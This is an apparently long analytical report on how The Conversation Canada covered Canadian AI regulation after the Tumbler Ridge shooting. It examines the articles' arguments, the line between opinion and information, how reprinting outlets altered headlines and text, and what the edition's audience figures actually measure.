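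Stevenson and da Mota argue that Canada's market is too small to make foreign companies follow its rules. Europe can set terms because no large company wants to lose 450 million customers. A separate Canadian regime would mostly burden Canadian firms, which already have to satisfy foreign regulators, and 85 per cent of the country's technology firms have fewer than ten employees. They would rather Canada persuade other countries to recognise each other's safety assessments, share documentation templates and run joint sandboxes. A company could then count an assessment it passed in one market towards approval in another.

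The argument about small firms is plausible, but some of the evidence offered for it is irrelevant. One example is the statistic that only a third of the promising start-ups Canadians founded in 2024 still have their headquarters in Canada. Canada had no general AI law in those years, so such a law can't have driven the others out. Foreign compliance costs might have, though money and customers abroad are at least as likely to be the reason.

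Coordination also wouldn't settle what should have happened before Tumbler Ridge, because recognising another country's assessment of a chatbot doesn't establish when its maker should call the RCMP. Stevenson and da Mota seem to accept this, since they list online harms, Indigenous data rights and government use of AI among the subjects that need Canadian rules. They object to a comprehensive law of the kind Blanchette wants.

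### Few articles on extreme risk

Some researchers fear that AI could escape human control and kill much or all of humanity. Eight web searches and one news search for articles on this subject by Canadian academics found none in The Conversation Canada. The search index holds few of the edition's pages, so the edition may well have published some.

In October 2025, The Conversation's wider network asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk, apparently for the Australian edition, and three said no. Mary-Anne Williams, who holds a chair in innovation at UNSW Sydney, backed a public statement against the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. She argued that medicine, science and education can benefit from AI without superintelligence. In an older article for the network, *Let’s focus on AI’s tangible risks*, a group of European AI researchers complained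 that speculative fears were crowding out more immediate problems.

The Canadian edition could have found authors on both sides of the debate over AI and human extinction in Montreal. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the Université de Montréal, told a House of Commons committee that he was already worried about extinction when he entered the field. According to the transcript at openparliament.ca, he had hoped to find that experts had good reasons not to worry, but found that almost nobody was thinking about it. Blake Richards of McGill and Guillaume Lajoie of the Université de Montréal take the other side. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, they and Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice-president, warned that talk of extinction may distract people from the harm AI can do now.

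In September, The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026) reported that the heads of some of the largest AI companies were calling for action on the risks to humans, and that President Trump strongly opposed such action. If the edition has published little on extreme risk, its readers have missed a disagreement among people who build and study AI in Canada.

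### Information or opinion?

These articles contain opinion, although White promised information without it. Outlets that reprinted them labelled them differently. The Tyee, a British Columbia news site, filed Bélisle-Pipon's first article under "Analysis", while Future of Good labelled it "OP-ED". The Tyee put his second article under "Opinion".

The first article mixes information with advocacy. Bélisle-Pipon explains what OpenAI did, which bills had died and what the privacy law permits, most of which a reader can check, and then argues for three proposals of his own. The second article is almost entirely advocacy, and parts of it are conjecture. He writes that OpenAI designed its concessions to head off binding legislation, but cites no document or statement that shows this. His claim may be a fair guess about how a company behaves under political pressure.

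Under the site's rule against omitting inconvenient facts, the second article should have mentioned the outside experts OpenAI said it had consulted. Explanation and advocacy are easier to tell apart in Blanchette's article, which explains the European act and openly advocates a Canadian version.

Bélisle-Pipon is a health ethicist who studies how AI should respond to vulnerable people, so he can speak with authority about confidentiality and about why users confide in a chatbot. His training gives him less authority on OpenAI's political strategy or on Canadian disclosure law, where he made his clearest mistake. SFU's *AI governance in the wake of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) nevertheless offered him to journalists the next day as an expert on AI governance in general. McGill University's *AI hallucinations and the courts* (2025) had done much the same with Blanchette a month before his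 article. As a management lecturer, Blanchette is well placed to discuss training at work, but whether the European act would suit Canada is also a question for a lawyer.

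## How far the articles travel: audience figures and traced reprints

Many people read articles from The Conversation Canada in a newspaper, a trade publication or a university's news pages, sometimes under a different headline, and never visit its site. University Affairs reported that about 70 per cent of the edition's page views in its first year came through other outlets. By November 2021 the share was about half, according to Srivastava (2021), a senior editor at the site.

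### How reprinting works

The ban on altering articles comes from a no-derivatives condition in The Conversation's Creative Commons licence. Under the *Republishing guidelines*, an outlet may change the text only to fit its own time, place and house style. Anything more substantial, including a translation, needs the author's approval. The outlet must credit the authors, their universities and The Conversation, and link back. It may publish just the first few paragraphs if it then sends readers to the full article. It may not sell the article separately or systematically republish everything. These are the American edition's rules; the European edition's were nearly identical in August 2026.

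Neither version mentions headlines. Nor does either require a reprint to include the author's disclosure statement.

The Canadian Press wire also carries all of the edition's articles to subscribing newspapers, as The Conversation noted on the site's first anniversary. A local paper with no reporter on AI policy can therefore run a professor's article on the subject much as it would any other agency story.

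Online reprints must include a counter, an invisible one-pixel image unique to each article. When someone opens the page, The Conversation records the page's URL and the type of browser, which helps it exclude bots. It uses the reader's IP address to find their city, then discards the IP address. The Conversation can therefore count how many times a reprint was opened, but not how many people opened it.

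The counter also misses some readers. Print editions don't need to include it, and other newsrooms sometimes interview an author and write their own story instead of reprinting the article. Scott White, the founding editor, called this "matching" in the University of Toronto's *Happy birthday! The Conversation Canada turns one*, and said he didn't mind it.

### What the audience figures measure

The largest audience figures are for the whole network. When the Canadian edition launched in June 2017, The Conversation reported 5.2 million users a month on its own site and a reach of 35 million through republication, an audience that the older editions had already built.

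The Canadian edition's figures are smaller. By its first anniversary in June 2018, it was averaging over a million views a month, with more than 13 million for the year. By November 2021, Srivastava reported, it had published more than 4,800 articles and drawn over 100 million views since its launch, and more than 500 outlets had reprinted its work. That works out to about 2.1 million views a month after the first year, roughly double the earlier rate. Since the share of views from other outlets had fallen, traffic on the edition's own site must have grown faster than traffic on the reprints.

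The Canadian edition's current audience is uncertain because no newer total could be found. The Australian and New Zealand articles averaged 12.3 million page views a month in 2025, including reprints, according to The Conversation's *2025 Stakeholder Report*. But the Australian edition launched six years before Canada's, so its figures are a poor guide to the Canadian audience.

Universities that promote the site to their staff often don't clearly separate the Canadian edition's audience from the global network's. *Carleton University on The Conversation Canada* offers academics a chance to reach over 4.8 million readers a month. The University of Calgary gives the same number but correctly labels it as monthly users of the global network. The number is lower than the 2017 figure and is probably out of date. University of Toronto Mississauga's *Calling all Academics* gives the network's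 audience through republication as both 50 million and 38.2 million in the same sentence. In 2024 The Conversation Canada gave the network's reach as 42 million readers a month and said that it sent content to more than 22,000 sites, the same round number of outlets as in 2017.

A view is a single opening of a page, a user is someone who visits during the month, and reach is an estimate that includes reprints. A student who opens three articles on The Conversation's site and a fourth in The Tyee is one user of the site but accounts for four views, and the reprint adds to the reach. Adding the 5.2 million to the 35 million would count her twice. Even careful writers swap the terms. The edition's most popular article in its first year, about the orgasm gap between men and women, had over 400,000 "pageviews" according to University Affairs and 450,000 "readers" according to the University of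 Toronto.

Averages are not much help either, because a few very popular articles can raise them a lot. UBC says that its scholars' articles average more than 23,000 reads each. In the first year, the orgasm article and a guide to watching eclipses, which had 204,000 views, together brought in about five per cent of all views, out of almost 900 articles. The Conversation US's *2025 Impact Report* describes a more extreme case, an explainer on a drug recall that people read 1.7 million times in less than a week, over 80 per cent of them through other news outlets. An article about a clause in Bill C-27 is unlikely to reach that many readers, but outsiders can't easily check because the figures for individual articles go to authors and member universities.

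Most of the audience is also abroad. In 2022, The Conversation's *Our fifth anniversary* reported that 69 per cent of readers were outside Canada, and Srivastava had earlier estimated that 40 per cent were in the United States. One Canadian article, on the supposed health benefits of standing desks, got 80,000 views within an hour or two because newspapers in Australia and New Zealand had picked it up. Articles about Canadian AI law probably have a more Canadian readership than that, though the edition hasn't published a breakdown by topic. Their total readership, even if large, would be a poor measure of how many Canadian voters or officials had read them.

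About three-quarters of the site's visitors in 2021 arrived through a search engine, so many readers of the AI articles may already have been looking for the subject. That share could have changed since, because AI tools now answer many questions without sending users to a publisher's site.

### Where three articles went

The 2024 article against AIDA and the two 2026 articles on the Tumbler Ridge shooting reached at least seven other outlets. Research Money, which covers research and innovation policy, reprinted the AIDA article on 17 April 2024, six days after the original, according to its *Mentions* page. HR Law Canada is for people who deal with employment law, and Future of Good covers charities and non-profits.

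| Article | Outlet | Kind | Date | Headline and form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDA | Western University | University | April 2024 | Full text, labelled "Expert Insight" |
| AIDA | Research Money | Trade | 17 April 2024 | Original headline without "The" |
| AIDA | HR Law Canada | Trade | No date shown | Original headline, full text |
| First on Tumbler Ridge | The Tyee | General news | 25 February 2026 | "The Tumbler Ridge Tragedy Reveals Canada's AI Regulation Failure" |
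| First on Tumbler Ridge | Education News Canada | Trade | 26 February 2026 | Original headline, opening paragraphs only |
| First on Tumbler Ridge | Future of Good | Non-profit sector | No date shown | Original headline after "OP-ED", full text |
| Second on Tumbler Ridge | The Tyee | General news | 23 March 2026 | "OpenAI's Bid to Avoid Regulation After Tumbler Ridge Is Working" |
| Second on Tumbler Ridge | Windsor Star | General news | 27 March 2026 | "OpenAI's safety pledges after Tumbler Ridge aren't AI regulation — they're surveillance" |

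The list is a minimum, since searches easily miss print editions and paywalled articles. Only The Tyee and the Windsor Star serve a general audience, and neither appears to have carried the AIDA article. Its known reprints went to one author's university and to two professional audiences. That narrow readership may have been useful for an article about a bill in committee, since employers and research companies had practical reasons to follow AIDA that most newspaper readers lacked.

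Some of the seven outlets are also weak evidence that an independent editor thought an article was worth running. Western employs Joanna Redden, the first author of the AIDA article. Education News Canada lists its extract among 44 press releases from The Conversation, so the extract looks more like The Conversation's own publicity than an editor's choice. HR Law Canada did choose what to run, but it often reprints The Conversation, including on subjects unrelated to AI, such as Ontario's minimum wage.

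Some publicity can be mistaken for a reprint. Toronto Metropolitan University's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* (2024) uses the original headline but only summarises the article, on behalf of a research program that Redden helps to lead. The summary does not mention her co-author, Fenwick McKelvey.

### What editors changed

The Tyee kept the opening of Bélisle-Pipon's first article word for word. It cut a reference to the minister's planned meeting with OpenAI on 24 February, which was out of date by the next day. The rules allow this cut. The new headline replaced "governance vacuum" with "regulation failure", which is blunter but close to what he argued.

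The second reprint changed more of the text, though its opening sentence is nearly the same. As first published on 18 March, Bélisle-Pipon's article said in its second sentence that Altman "secured commitments on both sides" when he met Solomon and Eby. This was confusing, since most of the commitments were things OpenAI itself would do. The Tyee wrote that he "offered commitments", and the Windsor Star wrote that he "made commitments to both sides". Both versions are clearer, but they also change who promised something to whom. That goes beyond house style, so The Conversation's rules would require the author's approval. He may have given it, or The Conversation may have revised its own text in the meantime.

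The Tyee's second headline is harder to defend. Bélisle-Pipon had warned what would happen if the government accepted OpenAI's pledges as sufficient, and he thought Canada still had leverage. The Tyee presented an open question as settled by writing that the company's bid to avoid regulation "is working". It also changed the subheading "Rational strategy, absent framework" to "Why OpenAI fights regulation", above a passage in which he says the company is not acting in bad faith. The lead author has to approve the original article's headline. The reprinting rules don't mention headlines, so a newspaper can argue that the choice is its own, but this headline changed the meaning enough that an editor following the spirit of the rules would have asked him first.

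Research Money rewrote most of the subheadings in Redden and McKelvey's article, changing "Withdrawal of AIDA" to an instruction to withdraw the act and consult the public. Its credit line says only that the op-ed "first appeared here", linking to the original without naming The Conversation. Future of Good left the text of Bélisle-Pipon's article unchanged but added a box above it headed "Why It Matters", which says that the lack of rules leaves "frontline responders" without a clear path to follow. Bélisle-Pipon does not make that point in the article.

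Reprinting an article unchanged can also mislead readers. HR Law Canada's undated copy of the AIDA article still says that a parliamentary committee is "currently" reviewing the act, which has since died. Someone who finds that page through a search could easily conclude that Canada is about to pass an AI law. The Tyee and Future of Good both reproduced Bélisle-Pipon's overstatement about therapists' legal duty to warn. If The Conversation corrected its own version, each outlet would still have to correct its copy.

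### From readers to influence

The federal research grant that helped founders Alfred Hermida and Mary Lynn Young launch the site also paid them to study how well it helped academics reach a wider public. "We're essentially their lab," White told the University of Toronto. In 2018, Hermida and Young presented a paper on the first year at a conference in South Africa. It said the main aim was to improve universities' capacity to share research, not to "save" journalism. They knew the project better than anyone, but they were also judging something they had built. By their measure, the site would succeed if more people saw academic work, even if no law changed as a result.

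Some people appear to use the articles as well as open them. In a letter for the fifth anniversary, a politics lecturer at Toronto Metropolitan University wrote that she gave the articles to first-year students, several of whom had bookmarked the site. A high school principal also praised the site as a source for students and staff. The Conversation invited these letters and chose which to print, so they show that such readers exist but not how common they are.

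Evidence that the articles influenced AI policy would have to come from other sources, such as a committee brief that cites one of them or an official who says that one changed a draft. The university pages and reprints contain no such evidence, but most of those with dates appeared within two weeks of the originals, too early to record much influence. It is unclear whether MPs or officials ever cited the articles.

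A later policy that closely resembles a proposal in an article is only weak evidence that the article influenced it. The federal AI register came after Redden and McKelvey called for one. But their article in The Conversation noted that many organizations, including Canada's Chief Information Officer Strategy Council, were already asking for public registers, and that Amsterdam, Helsinki, New York and Nantes had them. Three large labour organizations had also asked for AIDA to cover government departments. An official who wanted to create a register in 2025 could have got the idea from many other sources.
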